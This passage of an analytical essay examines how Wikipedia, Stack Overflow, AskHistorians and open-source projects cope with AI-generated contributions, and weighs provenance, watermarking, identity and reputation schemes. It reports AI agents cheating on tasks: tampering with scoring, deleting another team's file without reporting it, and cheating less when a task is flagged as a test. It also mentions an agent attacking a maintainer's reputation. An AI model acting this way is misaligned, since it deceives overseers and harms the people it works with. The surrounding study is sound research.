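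Fewer flags could mean that students use AI less or that they disguise it better, for example with "humanizer" programs that rewrite chatbot text. Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses. Pangram produced no false alarms on student work from 2015 until ChatGPT's release, but tests on human writing can't show how much AI writing gets through. Checking the citations in a random sample of unflagged articles would help, even if no one could tell whether AI wrote them.

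Even a citation that supports its claim may lead back to unchecked AI text. Next, a French news outlet, has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. According to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), Wikipedia found more than 30,000 references and footnotes citing 2,187 of them. An honest editor could summarize one of these pages accurately and pass every test of verifiability. The editor's reputation for care would then make a poor source look better. Wikipedia needs to track the reputations of sources as well as editors.

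### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow turned reputation into a public number. Under its traditional rules, an author earned 10 points when a reader upvoted an answer and 15 when the asker accepted it. Points brought privileges such as editing other people's posts without review. Pasting chatbot answers became an easy way to collect points, until the site banned it in December 2022.

*The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) reports that the number of new questions has since fallen by 76.5%, from 108,563 in November 2022 to 25,566 in December 2024. It also mentions a reported 50% loss of traffic, which Stack Overflow disputed. MITSMR Middle East's *Stack Overflow's Decline Signals a Bigger AI Knowledge Problem* points out that the decline began before generative AI and that many newcomers had long found the site dismissive.

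Questions can fall without any loss of trust in the answers, because a programmer who gets a working solution from a chatbot has no reason to ask strangers. If such substitution explains the decline, questions that chatbots handle well should have disappeared fastest, and several studies found this pattern. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) compared questions from the two years before ChatGPT's release with those from the three years after it, and found the greatest decline in easier topics and those on which Stack Overflow already had the most material. Knowledge at Wharton describes similar research by Neha Sharma, in which routine coding questions appear to have moved to AI tools while more novel problems still needed human expertise.

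The effect of chatbots also seems to have depended on the community. In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found no evidence of decline in Reddit's communities for software developers over the period they studied, and suggested that social ties protected them. Reddit users had access to the same chatbots, so the tools alone can't explain Stack Overflow's decline. But the comparison doesn't identify which difference between the two sites was responsible.

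It is less clear whether the best contributors are leaving. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland argues that they are, because of what he calls "signal compression". When anybody can post an answer that looks expert, expertise stops standing out and experts get less recognition for sharing it. InfrastructureNews (2026) reports that Ching found high-reputation users withdrawing at a faster rate in 2022. Some programmers already had AI coding assistants, but ChatGPT came out on the last day of November that year, so any change that began earlier in the year must have had at least one other cause. TechRadar's *'Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival'* and MITSMR Middle East describe neither a comparison group nor the size of the effect.

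Earlier studies differ on which users became less active. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarizes several of them. One found that activity fell 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, with similar declines among more and less experienced users and no significant change in how readers rated the posts. In another, Burtch and colleagues found that newer users accounted for most of the decline while experienced contributors stayed. The studies cover different periods and define experience differently, so they don't necessarily contradict Ching's results, but they make it risky to treat an exodus of experts as settled.

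Experts could also leave because traffic has fallen, even without any compression of signals. Fewer visitors mean fewer questions worth answering and fewer votes for a good answer. In terms of the stability condition, a good reputation is then worth less, so a volunteer has less reason to spend an hour on an answer even if readers can still recognize her expertise perfectly. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could compare the votes that experts and beginners get for answers to similar questions. Ching's explanation predicts that experts' relative advantage shrinks, especially on topics where chatbots write convincingly. If only traffic has fallen, both groups should get fewer votes, but experts should keep their relative advantage.

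### AskHistorians

AskHistorians, a Reddit community where experts answer questions about history, has tried to protect expertise by giving votes less influence. Gilbert, one of its moderators, explains that Reddit's voting system favors early answers, because they have more time to collect votes and Reddit shows posts with more votes to more people. A good historical answer takes time to write, so moderators remove short or shallow ones to leave room for it. AI makes this problem worse because it can produce a long answer as quickly as a person can post a joke or a link. Moderators now have to assess whether a writer is a person as well as whether the writer knows the subject.

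Gilbert says that the team has sometimes banned real people it mistook for bots, and that members increasingly accuse each other of using AI. The accused are often real experts, and one was a famous historian who had participated for years. Many of the accusations are against people who learned English as a second language or people with disabilities. Some of those falsely accused have left the community.

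In most of the earlier models, an honest mistake is equally likely to affect anyone. False accusations of AI use fall repeatedly on the same groups, so later observations may not correct them. Someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's will attract suspicion again with the next answer. AskHistorians removes public accusations, allows some uses of AI and lets people appeal, which should limit how far a false label spreads. Gilbert's account comes from a moderator's experience and gives no rate of false bans. Any such count would miss people who leave without appealing.

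### Open-source software

Open-source projects publish their code and let outsiders suggest changes, usually through "pull requests" on the hosting site GitHub. A maintainer reads each request and decides whether to merge it. If it is merged, the change appears on the contributor's public profile. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (Neil, 2026), a maintainer calls accepted changes "a kind of currency" because recruiters and hiring managers look at them.

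Neil describes three pull requests that his project received from an account with almost no activity since 2018. In all three, Anthropic's Claude had corrected spelling and grammar in code comments. The corrections were harmless and accurate, but Neil concluded that the contributor cared more about building a record of contributions than about improving the project, and he closed the pull requests without comment. He suspects that some people submit AI-written security reports for the same reason, since the public notice of a flaw traditionally credits whoever reported it.

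Image scoring would give this contributor a good label. The changes helped slightly, but they took almost no effort to produce and used a reviewer's time. If employers count accepted changes, contributors have a reason to look for the changes that are easiest to get accepted.

Projects also have reputations, measured partly by the stars GitHub users give them. Hao He and colleagues identified about six million suspected fake stars from 2019 to 2024. Most promoted short-lived projects that spread malware or stole information. For other projects, bought stars attracted real ones for less than two months and later became a liability. Buying stars is a simple form of Sybil attack and doesn't require AI, but agents running convincing accounts could make fake stars harder to detect.

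The Linux Foundation, which supports many large open-source projects, surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers about AI. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that respondents estimated about one in four incoming code changes was low quality or AI-generated. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to one in three, and maintainers of these projects now worry more about burnout than about code quality. Because the question grouped excellent AI-generated changes with bad ones written entirely by people, the figures are a better measure of how maintainers experience their workload than of how much of it is worthless.

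Contributors gave a more favorable account of themselves. Six in ten said they read AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it, and very few admitted to sending it unchecked. Some may be overstating their care, but both sides could be right. If 5% of contributors each send ten careless changes for every change anyone else sends, they produce about a third of all changes. Projects could then reduce most of the burden by limiting how much one account can submit, without suspecting every AI user.

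About a third of projects formally allow AI-assisted work, one in ten bans it, and the rest have no finished policy. Most written policies ask contributors to disclose AI use and take responsibility for the result, yet about one in five contributors never mention it. Where no rules exist, maintainers read the code themselves or trust people they already know, and about a quarter have no check. Three in four maintainers use AI tools to help review submissions. GitHub has responded to the pressure by letting projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from approved collaborators. This protects reviewers' time but leaves newcomers with fewer ways to earn a reputation.

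The curl project shows how hard it is to tell which change helped. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the project in 2025 as overwhelmed by false AI-written security reports. In January 2026 he ended the project's rewards for valid reports to remove the incentive to submit invented ones. By April, Zorz reports, Stenberg said that the invented reports had stopped and that curl was receiving more and more very good ones, almost all written with the help of AI. Ending the payments probably discouraged people who were only after money. But AI models were also getting better at finding real flaws, so the same people may have started sending better reports. A rule against AI-written reports would by then have excluded most of the useful ones.

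Contributors can also attack the reputation of the person who judges them, as the AI agent in the matplotlib episode did to Scott Shambaugh. One documented case is not enough to estimate how often this happens, and maintainers who give in to a threat, or merge poor work to avoid a dispute, may never tell anyone.

### Malicious releases from trusted accounts

Most of these new rules make projects more careful with strangers, but two of the best-known attacks on open-source software came from accounts that projects already trusted. In the first, an account named Jia Tan began sending useful changes in 2021 to xz Utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. Other accounts, which many investigators suspect belonged to the same operation, complained about slow progress and urged the overworked maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in February 2024 released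 a version with a hidden backdoor that could have let an attacker into servers around the world.

Jia Tan's record consisted largely of real work, so a system that scored each contribution accurately would have given the account a high score. Fear of losing a good reputation can't deter someone if a single betrayal is worth years of honest effort to them. Tighter limits on outsiders might have kept Jia Tan from getting started, but they would also have shut out honest newcomers who looked the same.

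The second attack used the accounts of honest contributors. In September 2025 a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud moved through npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. It stole developers' login credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their packages. The developers had earned their good reputations, but users were trusting accounts that someone else now controlled. A record of past conduct can't protect against this unless the system also confirms that the same person still controls the account, which is one purpose of the identity checks in the next section.

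Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the xz backdoor only because he investigated why logins on his computer were taking about half a second longer than usual. If the attackers had written more efficient code, the account they used might still have a good reputation. Known cases overrepresent deceivers who were careless or unlucky, so communities probably know much more about pasted chatbot answers than about patient, skilled deception. Randomly auditing work that reviewers have already accepted, including work by trusted members, would give a less distorted picture. But an audit might miss a backdoor as well hidden as the one in xz.

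## Proposals to prove where content comes from and who stands behind it

Reputation systems work poorly if contributors can escape a bad reputation by opening a new account or build a good one with fake supporters. Engineers and lawmakers have proposed two kinds of remedy. Provenance schemes attach a checkable history to content, while identity schemes limit how many accounts one party can hold or show who is responsible for them.

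### What disposable names cost

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated what a community loses when its members can change names for free. In their model, randomly paired players play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After each period, newcomers replace a share α of the players. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but a player who takes a new name looks exactly like a newcomer.

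When names are permanent, almost everyone cooperates because players can defect against anyone who misbehaved in the last period. A player who can change names freely can defect, gain 1 and return under a new name. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against them. When members stay for ten periods on average (α = 0.1), established players must defect in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers to make a fresh start unattractive. This lowers average payoffs by α/(2 − α), or about 5%. If members stay for only four periods, the loss is 14%.

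These dues fall on honest newcomers too, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does much better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. Established members have to be better off than newcomers, or nobody would keep a damaged name, and the community can't exempt genuine newcomers because it can't tell them from returning cheats. In the model, dues that benefit established members reduce total payoffs less than a trial period in which newcomers can do only low-stakes work. A software project might therefore do better to ask newcomers to test other people's changes than to make them wait a month.

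Charging for each new name would let a community trust newcomers immediately, but a fee hurts some people more than others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, members stay for ten periods on average, and money matters 100 times as much to poor members as to rich ones. The fee would have to be about 111 units to stop rich members from cheating and registering again. Poor members expect to gain at most 10 units from joining, so they would stay away. An operator who profits from hundreds of AI accounts is like the rich members in this example.

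*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) explains why it is hard to stop one party from running many accounts at once. Without an authority that certifies identities, one way for a member to check that two strangers are different people is to give both of them, at the same time, a task that one party could not do twice at once, such as a hard computational puzzle. But an attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as 100 people. If the member tests strangers at different times, the attacker can reuse one computer for any number of identities.

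Her other option is to accept strangers whom existing members vouch for, which fails once the attacker controls enough of those members. Douceur concludes that a large system needs a central authority, even if only an implicit one, such as the organization that oversees internet addresses.

### Signed records of origin

The best-known provenance standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A C2PA record goes through these stages:

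1. **Making.** A camera, editing program or AI tool creates a file and writes a set of statements about it, such as when it made the file and whether a generative model was involved. It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the statements and the hash with a private key.
2. **Carrying.** The record usually travels inside the file. If someone edits the file in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record that refers to the old one, so the records form a chain.
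3. **Checking.** The reader's software recalculates the hash, verifies the signature with the signer's public key and looks up whether a recognized authority issued the signer's certificate.
4. **Losing.** A screenshot leaves the record behind, as does copying text into a web form. Many platforms also strip such data from uploaded files. Readers can then recover the record only if somebody stored a copy and the content still carries a watermark or other feature that leads to it.

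Forging a record is therefore much harder than removing one. The system works well for contributors who want others to recognize their work, but readers can infer almost nothing about a file from a missing record. The signature usually belongs to the device or program rather than the person using it, and it proves only that the signer made the statements in the record. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer got the camera to sign an image from elsewhere.

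This system suits photographs better than Stack Overflow answers, which people paste in as plain text. Software projects have an older equivalent in which programmers can sign each change with a private key. The signature shows which key approved the change, but anyone who steals the key can sign too.

Marchal and colleagues would extend signed chains from files to the exchanges between AI agents. When one agent queries another, both would log the exact question, the first agent's credentials and its reason for asking. The reply would carry a signature and a summary of how the second agent weighed its sources. An agent that found a broken link in the chain could refuse the information or warn its user. If two trustworthy agents disagreed, a third could examine both logs. The logs would help a community trace where an error started, but Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of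 data could also be used for surveillance.

### Watermarks in images and text

A C2PA record accompanies the content, whereas a watermark is part of it. An image watermark slightly changes many pixels in a way that people cannot see but a detector can. It can survive a screenshot, which a signed record cannot, but it usually carries much less information, often little more than that a particular company's model produced the image.

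A text watermark has to influence the choice of words. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, software uses a secret key and the preceding text to favor part of the vocabulary before each new word, which makes the model more likely to choose from that part. A detector with the key then counts the favored words. If half the vocabulary is favored, 200 words of ordinary writing would contain about 100 favored words, with a standard deviation of 7. A watermarked text of the same length with 130 favored words is more than four standard deviations above that average, which would almost never happen by chance. In a 25-word comment, the same preference produces about 16 favored words instead of 12.5, only 1.5 standard deviations above average.

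Rewriting also weakens the signal. If someone replaces half of the 200 words, the expected count falls from 130 to 115 or fewer, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Code and factual statements leave less room for a watermark because few alternative words would be correct.

In tests, image watermarks generally survive compression and resizing, but a determined attacker can often remove them, for instance by having another AI model redraw the picture. Attackers can also imitate some watermarks, which would let them make a human author's work look machine-made. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can usually switch the watermark off.

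Even a reliable watermark can show only that AI was used, not whether the content is misleading. Marchal and colleagues note that people use AI for harmless changes such as removing a background, and that a genuine photograph can mislead when taken out of context. Readers also cannot assume that unmarked content came from a person. If a quarter of texts come from AI and 60% of those still carry a readable mark, about 12% of the unmarked texts come from AI.

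### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format. The Act originally required all of them to comply from 2 August 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), an amending regulation kept that date for systems placed on the market from 2 August and gave older ones until 2 December 2026. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

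Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that nobody has to mark content already in circulation before 2 August, although the European Commission recommends marking it where technically feasible. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Another part of the article requires "deployers", the people and organizations that use these systems, to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. This duty had no grace period. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* describes two exceptions. Tools that only assist with editing do not have to mark their output, and publishers do not have to label text that an editor has signed off. The second exception accepts an editor's responsibility in place of a label, which makes sense only if the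 editor has a reputation to lose.

The Act will probably do little directly for volunteer communities. Its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into a programming forum as a hobby probably has no duty to disclose it. The chatbot's provider has to mark the text, but any mark in the metadata disappears when the user copies the words.

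The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 to help companies comply. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) says that the code takes a layered approach that includes digitally signed metadata. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* explains that companies that sign can use the code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission and the AI Board assess it positively.

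Large companies have adopted both technologies. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) describes Google's work on the C2PA standard and its partnerships with Apple, NVIDIA, OpenAI and others on SynthID, Google's watermark. Meta has signed the code too, but PPC Land's *Meta faces 3 turnover fines in 5 days* quotes Meta's warning that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people". Signing a code is also little evidence of how often a mark is still there when a reader sees the content.

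### Who stands behind an account

Three proposals address accounts, because marks on content do not stop anyone from opening a second account. Personhood credentials show that a real person holds an account, agent identifiers show which AI system is acting and for whom, and vouching relies on existing members to admit new ones.

| Scheme | Who issues it | What it reveals | Cost to privacy and access | If an honest person lends it to an AI |
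|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personhood credential | A government, company or other body that checks each person once | That the holder is a person, but ideally not which person | The issuer may demand documents or body scans, which some people lack or refuse | The AI passes as human, and the lender suffers any ban |
| Agent identifier | The developer, the operator or a registry | The model, its owner and what it may do | Others can trace an operator's activity, and small developers may struggle to get certified | The record names the lender as the person who authorized the agent |
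| Vouching | Existing members | Who is willing to support whom | People without contacts cannot get in | Those who vouched may share the blame |

Friedman and Resnick described an early form of personhood credential, the "once-in-a-lifetime identifier". Each person can get only one for a given community, and it does not reveal her name. They explain the cryptography by analogy with a sealed envelope. A member writes a new pseudonym on a letter and seals it in an envelope with carbon paper. She signs the outside with her real name and sends it to an issuer. The issuer checks that she has not applied before and signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the letter. She can now prove that her pseudonym is valid, although the issuer has never seen it. She should wait a while before using it so that the issuer cannot guess from the timing that it is hers.

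Members can still use ordinary names, but others have reason to distrust anyone who does. In the model, this restores almost full cooperation without dues or fees. It also preserves the anonymity that people need in settings such as a support group for a stigmatized disease.

Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed personhood credentials in 2024 as a defense against AI accounts. Their version uses newer cryptography to give the holder a different pseudonym on each site, so that sites cannot link the pseudonyms. The difficult part is checking that nobody applies twice. To check this, the company World scans people's irises. Ford and Strauss (2008) suggested "pseudonym parties", where people collect their credentials in person. If all the parties happen at the same time, nobody can attend two, which satisfies Douceur's requirement to test everyone at once.

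If a community accepts credentials from several issuers, one person may hold a credential from each. A dishonest issuer could also create credentials for any number of invented people.

Permanent identities make wrongful bans more serious. A person whom AskHistorians moderators wrongly ban as a bot can return under another name. With an identifier issued once in a lifetime, that person could return only if the community heard appeals or let old bans expire. People writing in a second language are often falsely accused of using AI, so the scheme could permanently exclude some of the honest contributors it is meant to protect.

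The main weakness of personhood credentials against AI is that people can lend them. A credential proves that a person once obtained it, not that she is the one typing now. Frequent contributors to a site would risk a valuable reputation by lending their accounts to an agent, but people who never use the site lose almost nothing by renting out their credentials. If such people accept $20 each, an attacker can get 1,000 credentials for $20,000. That is enough to discourage a prankster, but perhaps not a company whose sales depend on its reviews. Checking more often raises the price, though a willing lender can pass the check again.

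Agent identifiers let an AI act openly for a person instead of using that person's account. Marchal and colleagues suggest that each agent carry a cryptographically secure credential listing details such as its owner or developer, the model version and the main data used in training. A site could then limit the agent to the tools it needs and require human approval for anything more. But a credential may become outdated or false if the operator can switch models without updating it. An operator who wants to avoid scrutiny can also omit the credential and pass the agent off as a person. Agent identifiers therefore work best on sites that already give unidentified accounts fewer rights.

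Vouching needs no documents or scans, but Douceur's analysis shows how an attacker can exploit it. If a community of 1,000 honest members admits anyone with five supporters, and members do not coordinate their checks, an attacker can present a different identity to each group of five and get 200 accounts. Once five of those accounts can vouch for others, the attacker can use them to create an unlimited number more.

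Limiting how often members can vouch would help contain fake accounts. If every account can vouch for only two others and each newcomer needs five supporters, each generation of fake accounts can be at most two fifths the size of the one before. An attacker with 200 accounts could reach only about 333 in total. The same limit would also keep an honest community from growing beyond about 1.7 times its original size. A workable version would have to give members new vouches as the people they supported proved trustworthy, but this would also reward patient attackers, such as whoever ran the accounts that pressed for Jia Tan's promotion.

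### Which part of an AI system should have the reputation

A human contributor is one person with one history, but an AI contribution could count toward the reputation of at least four entities: the instance that wrote it, the model it ran on, the developer that trained the model and the operator who deployed it.

A single instance of a model is the worst thing to attach a reputation to. An operator can start a thousand instances in the morning and delete them by evening, so a bad label on one is as easy to escape as a label on a free pseudonym. A reputation for the model would draw on far more evidence, because its copies share many habits. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, is an early example of what such a record could look like. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines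 its figures with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
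| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

These differences are large enough to help a site decide how closely to check an agent with no history. It could check every contribution from a model near the bottom of the table and only a sample from one near the top. The developer alone is a poor guide, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Small differences are less informative because the estimates are uncertain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its true rate could be close to that of either GPT-6.2 Sol or Gemini 4 Neon.

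A model's record is much less useful for predicting what a particular agent will do in a particular community. An agent's behavior depends partly on its operator's instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that strict rules against cheating reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5% on average, but four models cheated more in response. A model may also behave better when it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment that added a line to one task identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while an earlier version's barely changed.

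Rankings can also change with the test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie in Gray Swan's results, but Opus cheated about three times as often in peralice's wider benchmark. Neither test measured whether a model's answers about history or chemistry are correct.

An agent's own history can quickly correct a bad record inherited from its model. If an agent cheated 62.8% of the time, independently on each task, it would have less than a 1% chance of completing five tasks honestly. Five careful audits that found no cheating would therefore be strong evidence that the agent behaves better than its model's record suggests, provided it did not know about the audits. Distinguishing between agents that rarely cheat takes more audits. An agent that cheats 0.8% of the time has a 67% chance of completing 50 tasks honestly, but one that cheats 4.1% of the time still has about a 12% chance. Even a low rate can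 add up to many violations, since an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time cheats about eight times in 1,000 tasks.

The operator is probably the best party to hold responsible. Operators choose the model, write its instructions and decide how much to submit, and they can change any of these when their reputation suffers. A site could attach the lasting record to the operator and use the model version to decide how closely to check a new agent. The site would have to reconsider that decision whenever the operator changed models. Developers would still have a reason to improve their models, because operators would avoid models that damaged their reputation.

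This arrangement works only if operators cannot return under new names. A system could ensure this by letting each holder of a personhood credential register a limited number of agents, all of which share one record. Operators could then remain anonymous while still being tied to their agents' past behavior.

### Origin is not accuracy

Even perfect provenance shows only where a claim came from, so a signed answer from a known person using a known model can still be wrong, and an anonymous answer can be right. Provenance can still help because readers seldom judge an answer in isolation. If they can connect it to the same author's earlier answers, and somebody has checked those, they have a reason to trust it or to look more closely.

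For careful work to be the better choice, the chance that a fake is later held against the person responsible must exceed c/b. That chance is the product of three others: that somebody discovers the fake, that the community can trace it to the right party, and that the next potential helper acts on this knowledge. Provenance and identity schemes improve only the tracing, so how much they help depends on how often people check for fakes and find them. Suppose b is three times c, so that the overall chance must exceed one third, and everyone acts on what they know. If readers discover 40% of fakes, the community has to trace more than five in six of those. If they discover only 30%, faking remains the better choice even when the community can trace every one.

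## Proposals to rate contributors and reward honest reports

Few communities can check every contribution, so some rating schemes rely on indirect evidence, such as past ratings, agreement between people who usually disagree, or comparisons between reports. Others use occasional checks or complaints, backed by penalties. In terms of the earlier models, a scheme can help by lowering the error rate, making observers agree more often, or increasing the penalty for lying.

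### Adding up past ratings

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, estimate how likely a contributor's next piece of work is to satisfy others. After r good ratings and s bad ones, the estimate is

(r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

A newcomer starts with a score of 0.5, and a contributor with seven good ratings and one bad one has 8/10, or 0.8. Another good rating would raise this to 9/11 (0.82), and a bad one would lower it to 8/11 (0.73).

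Combining several ratings lowers the error rate. If raters misjudge good work one time in five, a good contributor has a 20% chance of scoring below 0.5 after one rating, but only a 2% chance after nine. This works only if the mistakes are independent, which they aren't when many accounts repeat one model's rating or when many readers mistake the same person's style for a chatbot's.

A long record of good ratings also keeps a person's score high after they stop deserving it. Someone with 98 good ratings and no bad ones would need 99 bad ones in a row to fall below 0.5. Jøsang and Ismail propose letting old ratings fade, for example by multiplying the totals by 0.9 before adding each new rating. Even a perfect record then counts as no more than ten good ratings, and seven bad ones in a row bring the score below 0.5. Fading also makes honest mistakes count more.

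The formula also counts every rating in full, whoever gave it. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good scores, earned by praising each other and making some honest sales. A site can make scores harder to inflate this way by giving more weight to raters with good records. Under the paper's formula for this weighting, praise from someone with seven good ratings and one bad one counts as about 0.6 of a good rating, while praise from an account with no record counts for nothing.

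### Weighting raters by their own standing

EigenTrust, an algorithm for file-sharing networks, applies this idea to every member at once (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*). Each member divides one unit of trust among those who have served them well. A member's score is the trust they receive, weighted by the givers' own scores. Because the scores depend on each other, the computer recalculates them until they settle, which took fewer than ten rounds in a network of 1,000 members.

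Colluders could exploit this by trusting only each other. To prevent that, the algorithm sends a fixed share a of all trust to a few members chosen in advance, such as the network's founders:

new score = (1 − a) × (weighted trust from others) + a × (share reserved for this member).

Suppose Ana is the only founder and trusts only Ben. Ben gives 80% of his trust to Ana and mistakenly gives 20% to a fake account, X. X and a second fake account, Y, trust only each other. When *a* is 0, trust moves to X and Y in every round and never returns, so they end up with all of it. When *a* is 0.2, Ana ends up with 41%, Ben with 33%, and the two fakes with a combined 26%. Adding another thousand fake accounts would leave the fakes' total at 26%, because trust enters their group only through Ben's mistake.

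In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, the algorithm greatly reduced bad downloads even when up to 70% of members belonged to a malicious group. It depends on choosing founders outside that group. It also assumes that members who provide good files are honest about others, but the experiment by Giardini and colleagues found only a weak link between generosity and honesty.

In the gossip models' terms, EigenTrust mainly increases agreement. Everyone ends up using the same set of scores, as if they had all consulted a single source.

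### Which scores resist fake accounts

In the example, X still gains by inventing Y. If X were alone and rated nobody, its trust would flow back to Ana, and its score would be 7% instead of 15%. Cheng and Friedman studied this problem in 2005 and set two standards. A score is "value-sybilproof" if creating fakes never gives any of the attacker's accounts a higher score than the attacker could have had alone. It is "rank-sybilproof" if fakes never help the attacker overtake someone who used to rank higher.

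They proved that no symmetric score is rank-sybilproof. A symmetric score depends only on the pattern of ratings and treats no member as special, so an attacker can build a fake copy of the whole community in which the top member's counterpart scores as high as the original. Loiseau (2016) states in the lecture notes *Network Economics* that the result holds even if the attacker can add only one account.

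Scores can resist fake accounts better if they measure trust from a chosen starting member. The max-flow method models each rating as a pipe of limited width, and an account's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the starting member. Fake accounts that only the attacker vouches for can't score higher than the attacker, which makes max-flow value-sybilproof.

*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes max-flow as rank-sybilproof too, but Loiseau's notes state that it isn't, and a simple example supports the notes. Suppose Dan has a score of 5, and 2 of those points reach him through an attacker whose score is 4. If the attacker stops vouching for Dan, Dan's score drops to 3 and the attacker overtakes him.

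PathRank, which uses only the single strongest chain of trust leading to each account, meets both standards. The chains leading to higher-ranked accounts don't run through the attacker, so the attacker can't break them. But PathRank ignores how many people vouch for an account, and that number is useful when most of them are honest.

Stannat and colleagues point out that even both standards together don't fully protect a site, because they apply to each fake account separately. Under max-flow, an attacker with a score of 4 can create a hundred accounts that each have a score of 4. If the site grants favors or votes to each account, the attacker gets a hundred times as many. The site could instead limit the total votes that pass through each link from an honest member, so that all the fakes behind one link share a single allowance. Lying takes more effort under these methods, because an attacker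 who wants more influence has to win more trust from real members.

### Agreement between opposing groups

If most of a community belongs to one faction, its favorites will have high averages whether or not they are accurate. Community Notes, on the social network X, tries to correct for this. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and others rate the notes. The core formula predicts each rating, from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful", as

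m + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n).

- m is the average rating across all notes.
- i_u is the rater's leniency.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness after allowing for who rated it.
- f_u is the rater's position on a scale between opposing groups.
- f_n is the note's slant on the same scale.

The computer chooses all these values together so that the predictions fit the actual ratings as closely as possible. It calculates the positions from who tends to agree with whom, without using any information about anyone's politics. In the core version, a note needs an i_n of about 0.4 before X shows it to everyone.

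Suppose m is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, 80 have position 1, and 20 have position −1. The table compares two notes that 80% of raters consider helpful.

| Note | "Helpful" among the 80 | "Helpful" among the 20 | Slant (f_n) | Helpfulness (i_n) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.2 | not shown |
| Broadly helpful | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.5 | shown |

For the one-sided note, the formula predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger group and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller one, which matches the ratings exactly. The slant explains the difference between the groups, so the note gets little credit for its popularity.

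This design also determines how a coordinated group could attack. In this example, another thousand supporters from the larger group would change nothing, but 14 accounts with a history of voting with the smaller group could get the one-sided note shown. Suppressing a note is easier, since seven such accounts could bring the broadly helpful note below the threshold. These numbers are only illustrative, because the real formula limits extreme values and X adds other safeguards. Still, the system seems most vulnerable where one side has few raters, and AI agents could build the necessary voting histories with little effort.

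Evidence on the notes is mostly favorable. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study that found 97% of the examined notes on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. In another study, reposts of misleading posts fell 46% after a note appeared. But notes often appear late and take effort to write, so X began admitting AI writers in September 2025.

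An AI writer must pass a test before it can publish. The site checks its 50 most recent notes for working links, abusive language and whether they address the post's claims without adding opinions. After that, the ratings its notes receive determine how many it can submit each day. The site subtracts the number of notes rated unhelpful from the number rated helpful and divides by the total, including undecided notes. A writer with 30 helpful notes, five unhelpful ones and 90 undecided ones has a rate of 25/125, or 20%, which allows the maximum of 500 notes a day. A rate of 10% allows only 50. By mid-2026, 65 accounts had started this process, 32 had published a note for rating and 19 were still active.

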